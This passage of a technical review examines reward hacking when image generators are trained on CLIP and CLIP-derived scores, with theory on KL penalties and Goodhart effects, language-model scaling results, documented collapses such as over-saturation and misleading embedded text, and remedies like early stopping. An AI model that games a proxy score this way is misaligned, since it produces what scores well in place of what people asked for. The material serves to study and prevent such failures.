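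*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty restrains the generator less as preferences become more certain. If one output always beats another, the ideal generator gives the loser a probability of zero, whatever the penalty's weight β.

They trace the problem to DPO maximising the log-odds of winning, log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability of winning. Raising q from 50% to 60% increases the log-odds about as much as raising it from 99% to 99.3%. A generator can therefore keep increasing the log-odds on comparisons it is already almost certain to win.

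Human labels can cause the same problem when there are few of them. If people prefer one image to another 80% of the time but only one person compares them, the recorded win rate is 100% or 0%. In D-Fusion, each image appears in only one of the original pairs, so this would happen with a human judge too. Over many similar pairs, however, people contradict one another, which keeps the implied reward gap small, whereas CLIP always ranks the same two images the same way.

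CLIP scores also vary between images for other reasons, so the labels don't always favor images that exploit an error. Suppose the exploiting images score 0.02 higher on average, and scores within each kind of image have a standard deviation of 0.03. An exploiting image then beats an ordinary one only 68% of the time. If the generator learns only how common each kind of image should be, DPO with β at 1 will still roughly double the odds of the exploiting kind in each round.

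Making the images in a pair more alike reduces this protection. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the exploiting image wins 92% of the time, and its odds rise almost twelvefold per round. D-Fusion deliberately makes the images in each pair alike, so if CLIP overrates the remaining difference, the generator should learn that difference faster.

The older method, with a separate reward model, is less prone to this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that reward models in practice don't fit extreme preferences perfectly, partly because developers regularise them to keep rewards from growing without limit. This imperfect fit keeps the KL penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this benefit. Stopping early helps, and D-Fusion in effect does this by making two passes per round, but the next round starts again from a new reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also propose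 IPO (identity preference optimisation), which aims for a finite gap.

### Proxy and true scores in language models

The best measurements of a true score falling while a proxy rises come from work on language models. Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true score and called it the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on these labels.

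The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

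best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly losses offset it. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to its starting level at d = a / b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1) / n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is 10. The prediction held, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

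They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn that length is good without limit, and the language model will then produce answers that are much too long. Something similar could happen with CLIP if web pictures that clearly show their subject tend to have plain backgrounds. CLIP might then give high scores to ever plainer pictures, including some too plain for any photographer to have published.

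Several other results bear on how a developer might use CLIP:

- Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.
- A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- A KL penalty gave a higher proxy score at a given divergence but no measurable improvement in the gold score. Its effect was like that of stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

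They also considered online training, in which developers train a new reward model on fresh human labels in each of k rounds. If a and b stay the same, the formula predicts that the final gold score will be higher by b × d × log k. They did not test these assumptions in their experiments. More importantly, the benefit comes from updating the judge. D-Fusion generates new images in every round but keeps the same frozen CLIP as its judge, so this argument for online training does not apply to it.

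Improving the judge is also harder than the first result suggests. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that scaling up a reward model isn't always practical, because it usually starts from an extensively trained model. A larger CLIP may not help either, since size made almost no difference to its agreement with people on the Discord choices.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, in language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. These methods have no separate reward model, so the problem doesn't depend on having one to exploit. IPO's finite target, which is meant to keep the KL penalty working, did not prevent it.

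A later study asks how far the optimisation should go for a given amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as choosing from a large set of answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution. They prove that the average gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, can't exceed

√( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

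K is the KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons by the true judge, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Allowing more divergence helps only until K reaches the logarithm. After that, the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are best, and a developer who continues risks optimising for the proxy's errors.

To test this, they trained proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the gain by only 40%.

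The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for plain log M. The square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies. All the tests reweighted or selected existing answers, and none trained a language model against the proxy.

Whether CLIP labels 25,600 images or 25 million, its labels add no information about people's preferences beyond what CLIP already contains. If the theory carries over to images, M stays fixed while repeated rounds increase K, so further training must stop being useful at some point. The theory doesn't give that point for CLIP, which learned from captions and not from comparisons.

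None of these experiments used images, and the two with a gold model treated a network's output as the truth. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out mistakes by human labellers, such as choosing an answer that only looks right. Their proxies were at least trained to imitate the gold score, whereas plain CLIP was never trained to imitate people's preferences. The curves are good evidence that gains can reverse, but they don't show how many rounds D-Fusion can safely run.

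### When a KL penalty gives no protection

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely. The title comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

The result concerns heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose one output in a million has a score at least 10,000 too high. If training raises the frequency of such outputs to one in a thousand, the average score rises by about 10 or more. The KL divergence from the original generator is only about 0.006, because the other 999 outputs are almost unchanged. Their quality is also unchanged, so the generator is no better despite its much higher average score.

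If the errors have a heavy enough tail, even larger and rarer errors give the same gain in score with less KL divergence. The score can then rise without limit while the KL divergence falls towards zero. The proof covers any process in which each choice determines the next state and the reward depends only on the final result. Denoising is such a process when the choice is the next noisy image, as in the stepwise version of DPO by Yang and colleagues.

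CLIP similarity avoids this particular failure because a cosine can't exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents it. If the average score is 0.30 and one image in a million scores 0.50, those images would have to make up about 10% of the output to raise the average by 0.02. The KL divergence would then be about 1.06, almost 180 times as large as in the heavy-tailed example, for a much smaller gain.

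A bounded score doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking, since the earlier "sandwich" example involved scores of 0.33 or less. The bound also applies only to the cosine, not to the reward gap that DPO infers from a ranking.

The paper proves a more encouraging result for errors with light tails, like those of a normal distribution. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models for language mostly appeared light-tailed. The scores of one of them, Starling 7B, were close to normally distributed on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model.

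That seems to conflict with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, because features that raise the proxy's error may also make an answer worse. They do not rule out that the reward models Gao and colleagues used had heavy tails.

Repeated selection on a proxy score can go wrong even when the score is right on average. In one example, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, and makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise expected quality much beyond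 one standard deviation above the average.

CLIP's errors probably depend on how good the image is. For example, the written word "sandwich" may raise an image's score most when the image shows no sandwich, because an image with a clear sandwich already matches the word. If so, the largest errors would be in the scores of images that fail the prompt.

### Retraining on chosen images

Compounding does not require DPO or a KL penalty. A developer could generate pairs of images, keep the winner of each pair and retrain the generator to imitate the winners. Let q be the share of images that exploit an error, and suppose they beat all other images. A winner is free of the exploit only if both images in the pair are, so:

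new share = 1 − (1 − q)²

While q is small, each round almost doubles it. A share that starts at 1% reaches 47% after six rounds and 92% after eight. If the exploiting images win only 68% of their comparisons with the others, as in the earlier example, their share takes 15 rounds to pass half, but it still approaches 100%.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses this kind of loop, in which a model retrains on selected samples of its own output. As the title says, the process optimises human preferences when the selection reflects them. If the samples are selected by CLIP score instead, the same reasoning implies that the loop will optimise for high CLIP scores, including mistaken ones.

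Unlike the scaling experiments, this line of work includes tests on images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Airplanes were the most preferred class, and under honest selection the generator produced more of them with each round of retraining. This shows how a steady preference for one kind of image can crowd out others, though it is not reward hacking, because the preference was intended.

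In the same study, an attacker corrupted some of the choices. Mixing real pictures into the training data moved the generator's output back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend against the attack. No attacker chooses CLIP's errors, so they may do less damage per label, but they recur in every round.

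## How image generators have exploited the scores they were trained on

Image generators have exploited many kinds of scores, but not every case is good evidence about CLIP. The clearest test of plain CLIP with human judges was done on single images, without any training. The clearest records of a generator getting worse over a long training run involve other scorers, only some of which were built from CLIP.

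### Plain CLIP as a guide during denoising

In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of steering OpenAI's GLIDE generator towards its prompt during denoising, without changing the generator's weights.

CLIP guidance takes the average that the generator predicts at each step and shifts it in the direction that raises CLIP similarity fastest:

new μ = μ + s × σ_t² × gradient of (v · c)

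Here v is CLIP's vector for the current noisy image, c is its vector for the prompt, σ_t² is the variance of the step, and s sets the size of the shift. Ordinary CLIP was trained only on clean images, so the researchers trained a version on noisy ones.

Classifier-free guidance uses no judge. At each step the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

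new prediction = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

Nichol and colleagues compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance at equal levels of FID, a statistical measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more. They suspected that it was finding adversarial examples, images that score highly because of features that mean nothing to a person.

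To check, they showed people two images at a time and asked either which looked more like a photograph or which better matched the caption. They collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Method | Match with caption | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
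| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |

By these ratings, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance about 71% of the time on realism and 62% on matching the caption. CLIP score therefore ranked the two methods in the wrong order even on caption matching, the quality it is supposed to measure. CLIP guidance was still better than no guidance, which it would beat about 69% of the time on matching the caption but only 52% on realism.

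The researchers guided the generator with their own noise-trained ViT-L CLIP model and measured the score with the public ViT-B/16 version. Images that got undeservedly high scores from one model apparently tended to get them from the other too, perhaps because half of the guiding model's training data came from the original CLIP's dataset. A developer who trains on one CLIP model and evaluates with another may therefore get little protection against reward hacking.

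This failure occurred during the steps of generating a single image, without any training rounds. It may overstate the danger for a method like D-Fusion, because a gradient shows exactly how to change an image to raise its score, while D-Fusion uses CLIP only to choose among finished images. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that training methods with access to a reward's gradient are more prone to reward hacking.

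The same paper includes a test closer to D-Fusion's use of CLIP. People compared GLIDE's images with those of DALL-E, an older OpenAI generator, with and without CLIP reranking of DALL-E's images. In reranking, the generator makes many images for a prompt (256 for the samples printed in the paper) and CLIP picks the best. At one of DALL-E's settings, reranking cut GLIDE's win rate on matching the caption from 80% to 69%, while its win rate on realism rose from 84% to 87%. At another setting, GLIDE's win rate fell from 83% to 71% on matching the caption and from 91% to 89% on realism.

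When CLIP only chose among finished images, the ones it chose matched their captions better in people's judgement and looked about as realistic as before. This is encouraging for a single round of selection, but it doesn't show what happens when the generator trains on the chosen images and CLIP selects again.

### Plain CLIP as a training reward

*RAFT* (2023) trains a generator in rounds. In each round, the generator makes several outputs for every prompt and learns to imitate the one that scores highest. For images, the method used an OpenCLIP model's score to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had often followed the style words in a prompt and ignored the objects.

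The paper illustrates the improvement with a few example images. These are reasonable evidence that CLIP can correct this fault, but they can't show how often the correction works or when further rounds would start to do harm.

The same method produced a more informative failure in a language model. In an early experiment, the reward model mistakenly gave higher scores to answers containing emoji and "#", and the language model soon put both in random places. The researchers noticed because the variety of the selected answers dropped quickly. They fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the bad answers before the next round of training.

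The equivalent for images would be for a person to look at the images that win on CLIP score, which takes little time. If the word "sandwich" starts to appear on signs in those images, the person can see it before the generator learns much from them. D-Fusion also produces a set of winning images in every round, so the same check would work there.

The B²-DiffuRL experiments described earlier show drift under plain CLIP more clearly. The model trained with DDPO began producing cartoon animals and plain backgrounds within 25,600 scored images.

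Recent systems often combine CLIP with other scores. Hong and colleagues list two, DanceGRPO and AR-GRPO, that train on CLIP together with a version of HPS v2. If a generator trained this way starts making bad images, it is hard to know which score caused the problem.

### Scorers built from CLIP

HPS v2, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor may share some of CLIP's weaknesses and have others that come from their own training data.

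In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) followed the gradient of a score back through the denoising steps and into the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4. This method, DRaFT, raised scores from the LAION aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than DDPO did.

The aesthetic run used only 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. Runs of this size lasted 2,000 updates with four images each, or about an hour and a half on four of Google's specialised chips. The images improved at first and then became nearly identical, all versions of one high-scoring picture. An average score would not have revealed the collapse, because every version scored well. The researchers saw it by looking at images from successive stages of training.

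Training on HPS v2 made images more colourful and less like photographs. The size of the gain in score is also a warning sign. On the HPS v2 benchmark, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.270 before this training, and eight ordinary generators ranged from 0.236 for GLIDE to 0.279 for Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. After about eight hours of training on HPS v2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.354. That gain is almost twice the difference between the worst and best of the eight, and it seems unlikely that people would see an improvement that large.

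When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore instead, the HPS v2 score rose only to 0.287. Both scorers come from the same OpenCLIP model and learned from people's choices, yet training on PickScore raised the HPS v2 score about a fifth as much as training on HPS v2 directly. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the two sets of human choices, but much of the gain from direct training was probably specific to HPS v2.

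Training on these scorers can still make images match their prompts better. Clark and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of PickScore, HPS v2 and the aesthetic score. For the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", this raised the share of faithful images from less than half to almost all. They credit the improvement to PickScore and HPS v2, which compare an image's vector with the prompt's vector, as CLIP does.

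The same model had also learned to add detail everywhere and sometimes produced an elaborate picture when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. This may well have happened because more detail raised the score on most prompts.

### The collapse under HPS v2

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked HPS v2 training on a newer generator, FLUX.1-dev. The HPS v2 score rose throughout, but at around step 160 the images became severely over-saturated, with colours far too strong to look natural.

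They also trained the generator on other rewards and compared the results. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model that scores images. UniGenBench is the researchers' own alignment test, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets specific requirements of its prompt. Gemini's verdicts matched the majority of five people on 83% of 400 sample checks. Higher is better in every column.

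| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS v2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPS v2 plus CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
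| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Training on HPS v2 lowered both alignment scores but raised all three held-out measures of quality (PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor). If these figures come from the same stage of training as the over-saturated examples in the paper, the quality scores rose despite an obvious fault. A shared basis in CLIP would not fully explain this, because ImageReward is not built on CLIP. But all three were trained on human ratings or choices, and may have acquired a similar bias towards strong colours.

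Adding plain CLIP to the reward reduced the over-saturation without removing it, and brought both alignment scores back above the original model's. On GenEval's counting prompts, HPS v2 alone lowered the score from 71.6 to 62.8, and adding CLIP brought it back to 71.8. CLIP handles numbers poorly, so it probably helped mainly by reducing the influence of HPS v2, not by recognising the right number of objects.

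### When normalisation magnifies small differences

Wang and colleagues blame much of the collapse on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the reinforcement-learning method they used. For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of images, scores them and converts each score into an advantage, which sets how strongly the update favours or discourages that image:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

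Suppose four images score 0.34, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.26. The average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.032, so the advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Another four images score 0.304, 0.302, 0.298 and 0.296. These differences are a tenth as large and may mean nothing, but the standard deviation is also a tenth as large, so the advantages are the same. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage.

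In the experiments, all eight images for a prompt started from the same noise, which tends to make the images look alike and their scores close. HPS v2 gave more tightly grouped scores than UnifiedReward and led to reward hacking sooner. That fits the explanation, but a comparison of two scorers can't rule out other explanations.

The problem could also affect training on plain CLIP scores. Hu and colleagues, who use CLIP as a reinforcement-learning reward, also divide by a standard deviation. But their standard deviation includes scores from all earlier rounds, so one group of near-identical images would not produce such inflated advantages.

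Pref-GRPO replaces the score with a win rate. A vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

win rate of image i = number of images it beats / (G − 1)

G is the number of images in the group. In a timing test with groups of eight images, comparing the 28 pairs raised the time spent on rewards from three to seven seconds per training step.

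The Pref-GRPO paper argues that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so dividing them by their standard deviation no longer magnifies trivial differences. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the judge ranks eight images in a clear order, the advantages run from 1.53 to −1.53 whether the images differ a lot or hardly at all.

Win rates limit how much a single image can influence training. With raw scores, an image that scores far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65. With win rates and a clear ranking, the top image gets at most 1.53. If the extreme score comes from garish colours, this limit slows the generator's move towards them. D-Fusion gets the same benefit by sorting images by CLIP score instead of using the score directly.

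Wang and colleagues also tested win rates without the new judge. They converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates by counting each image as beating every image with a lower score. Training directly on the scores had gradually made the generator's images unnaturally dark. Training on the win rates greatly reduced this darkening, which is good evidence that the form of the reward matters.

Converting the scores accounts for little of the improvement in alignment, however, raising the UniGenBench result by 0.7 points. Using a model that compares images directly raised it by another 5.1 points.

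Pref-GRPO's UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9 when the researchers reversed 10% of the judge's decisions at random. Random reversals are a milder test than CLIP's mistakes, which tend to favour the same features every time.

Adding plain CLIP to Pref-GRPO raised the UniGenBench score to 70.0 and the GenEval score from 70.5 to 71.3. Image quality scores fell slightly, and there was no obvious reward hacking. The gains are small, but they suggest that CLIP can help with text-image alignment when another judge keeps the images from deteriorating.

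### Scores that do not come from CLIP

A generator can exploit even an exactly measured score if the score doesn't reflect what people want from an image. Clark and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, as measured by file size. With too much training, the images filled with fine texture and their subjects became harder to recognise. One octopus ended up with more than eight arms.

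Black and colleagues found that a generator could also raise its score by putting text in its images that misled the vision-language model scoring them.

The study by Hong and colleagues, published in January 2026, compares several kinds of reward on one generator. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece instead of by denoising, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards were:

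- HPS (the HPS v2 scorer).
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things in the prompt are present.
- ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. The researchers followed eight automatic scores and looked at the images.

When HPS was the reward, backgrounds became vivid, colours became too strong, and scores for generating the right objects fell. The 1-billion-parameter model's scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps with this reward, so its graphs stop there. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler scenes centred on the named objects. The scores used as rewards rose, while scores for beauty and human preference fell. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier results, but the colours were still too strong.

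Under every reward, some images had structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. To find out why training did not remove these faults, Hong and colleagues put together 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were for the same prompt, but only one had visible structural faults. The table shows how often each scorer gave the faultless image the higher score, with ties counting as half.

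| Scorer | Preferred the sound image |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 42% |
| HPS | 53% |
| ORM | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

HPS performed at about chance level. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in about 70% of the pairs, so they seldom scored the faulty image higher but usually provided no training signal against it.

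ArtifactReward is the researchers' own remedy. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic faults, and uses the probability of "no" as the score:

ArtifactReward = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

They used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question automatically, without retraining Qwen. If any of those images are also in the test pairs, the 80% figure is too high.

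On WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as its judge, training the larger Janus-Pro on HPS alone lowered its realism score from 0.547 to 0.475. Training it on both HPS and ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.661. The beauty score was 0.582 with both rewards and 0.653 with HPS alone, a difference the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour.

Training on a score may help a weak generator but harm a better one. On the benchmark, HPS training raised the smaller Janus-Pro's realism from 0.355 to 0.452 and also improved its consistency with the prompt. This generator had a lot of room to improve, and by GPT-4o's judgement the gains outweighed the garish colours. For the larger Janus-Pro, both realism and consistency fell.

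ArtifactReward is also a learned score, so a generator might eventually produce faults that Qwen misses. Adding it also did not always help. On another benchmark, the larger model's overall score was 1.015 when ArtifactReward was added to HPS and Grounding DINO, compared with 1.016 without it.

### Which failures CLIP's weaknesses would predict

Structural faults are probably the failure most likely to also occur with plain CLIP. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and a bent tennis racket still matches the word "racket". It also shrinks images before scoring them, which can hide an extra finger. Hong and colleagues did not test plain CLIP, but HPS did not reliably detect these faults even after further training on human preferences, and there is little reason to expect CLIP to do better without that training.

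CLIP's past errors suggest that generators trained on its scores could also exploit misleading text. The judge in the experiment by Black and colleagues made the same kind of mistake as CLIP did with the apple labelled "iPod". A generator can learn this trick from CLIP's scores only if it sometimes puts legible words in its images, so newer generators, which tend to produce clearer text, may learn it more easily.

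CLIP's score is a poor measure of whether an image shows the right number of objects in the right positions, so training on it would probably do little to correct errors in either. Such errors could become more common if another feature raised the score while making counts or positions less accurate, though CLIP's weakness doesn't directly predict this. Counting got worse when Wang and colleagues trained on HPS v2. The evidence on positions is mixed. HPS v2 training lowered the score for two-dimensional layouts from 28.0 to 22.1 on the T2I-CompBench benchmark but raised the position score from 18.5 to 21.0 on GenEval.

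CLIP responds mainly to whether the named objects are present, which could also explain the plain backgrounds and simple scenes. Grounding DINO and ORM have a similar focus and led to similar scenes, which makes this explanation more plausible for the blank backgrounds under plain CLIP.

The over-saturated colours and dark images seem to come from what HPS v2 and UnifiedReward learned in their own training, so a developer who uses plain CLIP has no particular reason to expect them. Tests of CLIP's errors would not have predicted either problem. The collapse into near-identical images can happen with any judge that scores each image separately, whether or not it shares CLIP's weaknesses, because it can give the same picture full marks every time.

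The cartoon animals are the most awkward case, because they did appear in training with plain CLIP scores, yet tests with swapped nouns and reordered captions would not have predicted them. Those tests check whether CLIP recognises the content of a picture, and a cartoon bear washing dishes has the right content. Predicting the change would have required testing whether CLIP gives cartoons higher scores than photographs for that prompt.

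## Limiting the optimisation

As the cartoon animals showed, a developer can't list in advance every feature that CLIP overrates. But even unknown errors do less damage if the generator isn't optimised too heavily for the score. Most of the remedies below keep the learned score and limit the optimisation, while others add other scores.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training while the images are still improving. This takes no extra work in itself, but the developer needs to know when to stop, and the training score can't show this because it usually keeps rising after the images stop improving.

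*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* illustrates the problem for plain CLIP with a run that trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP similarity alone, backpropagating the score's gradient through the last two denoising steps. The researchers also tracked three other scores. ICT estimates how much of the prompt's content appears in the image, while HPS v2 and HP estimate human preference. The table shows the change from the original model.

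| Score | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS v2 | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Stopping at step 200 would keep almost half of the CLIP gain with hardly any loss in preference scores, but ICT had barely moved by then. Stopping at step 300 would keep most of the ICT gain, but most of the drop in HPS v2 had already happened. The last hundred steps don't seem worthwhile, since CLIP gained less than one percentage point and HP lost more than three. No stopping point keeps all the gains without any loss, and only the held-out scores show this trade-off. The step numbers don't carry over to D-Fusion, which doesn't use CLIP's gradient.

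Simple statistics may not show when damage begins. In another test from the same paper, human experts saw damage from HPS v2 starting at step 200, but neither the average nor the spread of the scores showed a clear warning. A measure of how far the distribution of scores had shifted did jump, but for all four scores at once, so it didn't show which one was responsible.

Having GPT-4o inspect the images worked better. Given descriptions of the damage that each score tends to cause, it agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples. The researchers ran this check every 100 steps, at $0.015 per check, and went back to an earlier saved copy of the model if it found damage.

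Stopping early leaves CLIP's errors in place. It avoids only the exploits that training has not yet reached.

### A penalty for leaving the original model

A KL penalty lets training continue but makes large departures from the reference model expensive. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) gives the usual objective for image generators, in which the penalty adds up over the denoising steps:

average of ( reward of the finished image − β × Σ_t KL_t )

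With μ as the generator's prediction for a step, μ_ref as the reference model's and σ_t² as the variance, the divergence at that step is:

KL_t = ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²)

Doubling the distance between the two predictions quadruples the penalty, so small changes are cheap and large ones are not.

GRPO's second restraint, clipping, removes the incentive to move a step's probability more than a set fraction away from its value when the generator made the images. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that clipping has no effect if the generator being updated is always the one that made the images. Otherwise, clipping limits the change from each batch but not the total change from the original model.

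Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, tested training with and without a KL penalty. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model, which normally turns noise into an image without random draws. GRPO requires each step to have a probability, so they added randomness to the steps. They trained separate models on GenEval's object checks, on the accuracy of text in the images and on PickScore. They did not train on ImageReward or on DeQA, an automatic rating of image quality.

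| Training score | KL penalty | Result on that score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

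On the first two tasks, the penalty prevented most of the damage and barely lowered the final training score. On PickScore, image quality did not drop even without the penalty, but different seeds then gave nearly identical pictures in a single style. Neither DeQA nor ImageReward detects this loss of variety.

Gao and colleagues found that, in language models, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. Liu and colleagues say the two are not equivalent for their image generator, because the penalised model eventually reached the same high reward as the unpenalised one and produced better images. The GenEval rows support this, unless the unpenalised model reached 0.95 well before its quality fell. Training with the penalty took longer, and the developer must tune β to keep the divergence small.

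In theory, a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model limits an exploit but does not remove it, as in the earlier example of the word "sandwich" on a sign. Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts.

He et al. report a clearer sign that a KL penalty delays reward hacking rather than preventing it. They applied the penalty to DiffusionNFT, an online method that trains a generator without computing the probabilities of its steps, and used GenEval as the reward. Between steps 400 and 1,200, the GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90. Over the same period, ImageReward fell from 1.14 to 0.89 and HPSv3, a newer preference score, fell from 11.5 to 10.0, though both remained above the original model's values.

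None of these experiments used CLIP similarity as the reward. The penalty also limits optimisation less reliably when DPO uses CLIP's labels, because labels that never contradict one another weaken it.

### Renewing the reference within a limit

Keeping the original reference may give up real improvements, while renewing it every round, as D-Fusion does, leaves the total distance unlimited.

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, propose a compromise. They replace the reference with the current generator every 16, 32 or 64 steps and measure how far the reference has moved from the original model. Once the distance passes a threshold, they freeze the reference. They estimate the distance like this:

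distance ≈ T × average of ( KL(q ‖ p_ref) − KL(q ‖ p_original) )

Here T is the number of noise levels and q is the correct way to remove a little noise from a known image. The formula therefore measures how much worse the reference has become at removing noise from images than the original model. The researchers calculate it on a few winning images from each batch, which keeps the amount of computation low.

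The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on the human-labelled pairs in Pick-a-Pic. When the reference model was updated often and no limit was set, the generator lost its ability to make good images and PickScore dropped sharply. The table compares the limited version with other ways of letting the generator move further. The CLIP column appears to show the plain cosine similarity multiplied by 100.

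| Method | PickScore | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, fixed reference | 21.36 | 33.84 | 0.32 |
| Weaker penalty (β of 1,000 instead of 5,000) | 21.26 | 33.55 | 0.23 |
| Learning rate five times higher | 19.75 | 29.81 | −0.39 |
| Renewed reference, returned to the original at the limit | 21.50 | 34.17 | 0.38 |
| Renewed reference, frozen at the limit | 21.88 | 34.40 | 0.58 |

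The last row leaves out a separate change that gives more weight to early denoising steps, which raised PickScore slightly further, to 21.93.

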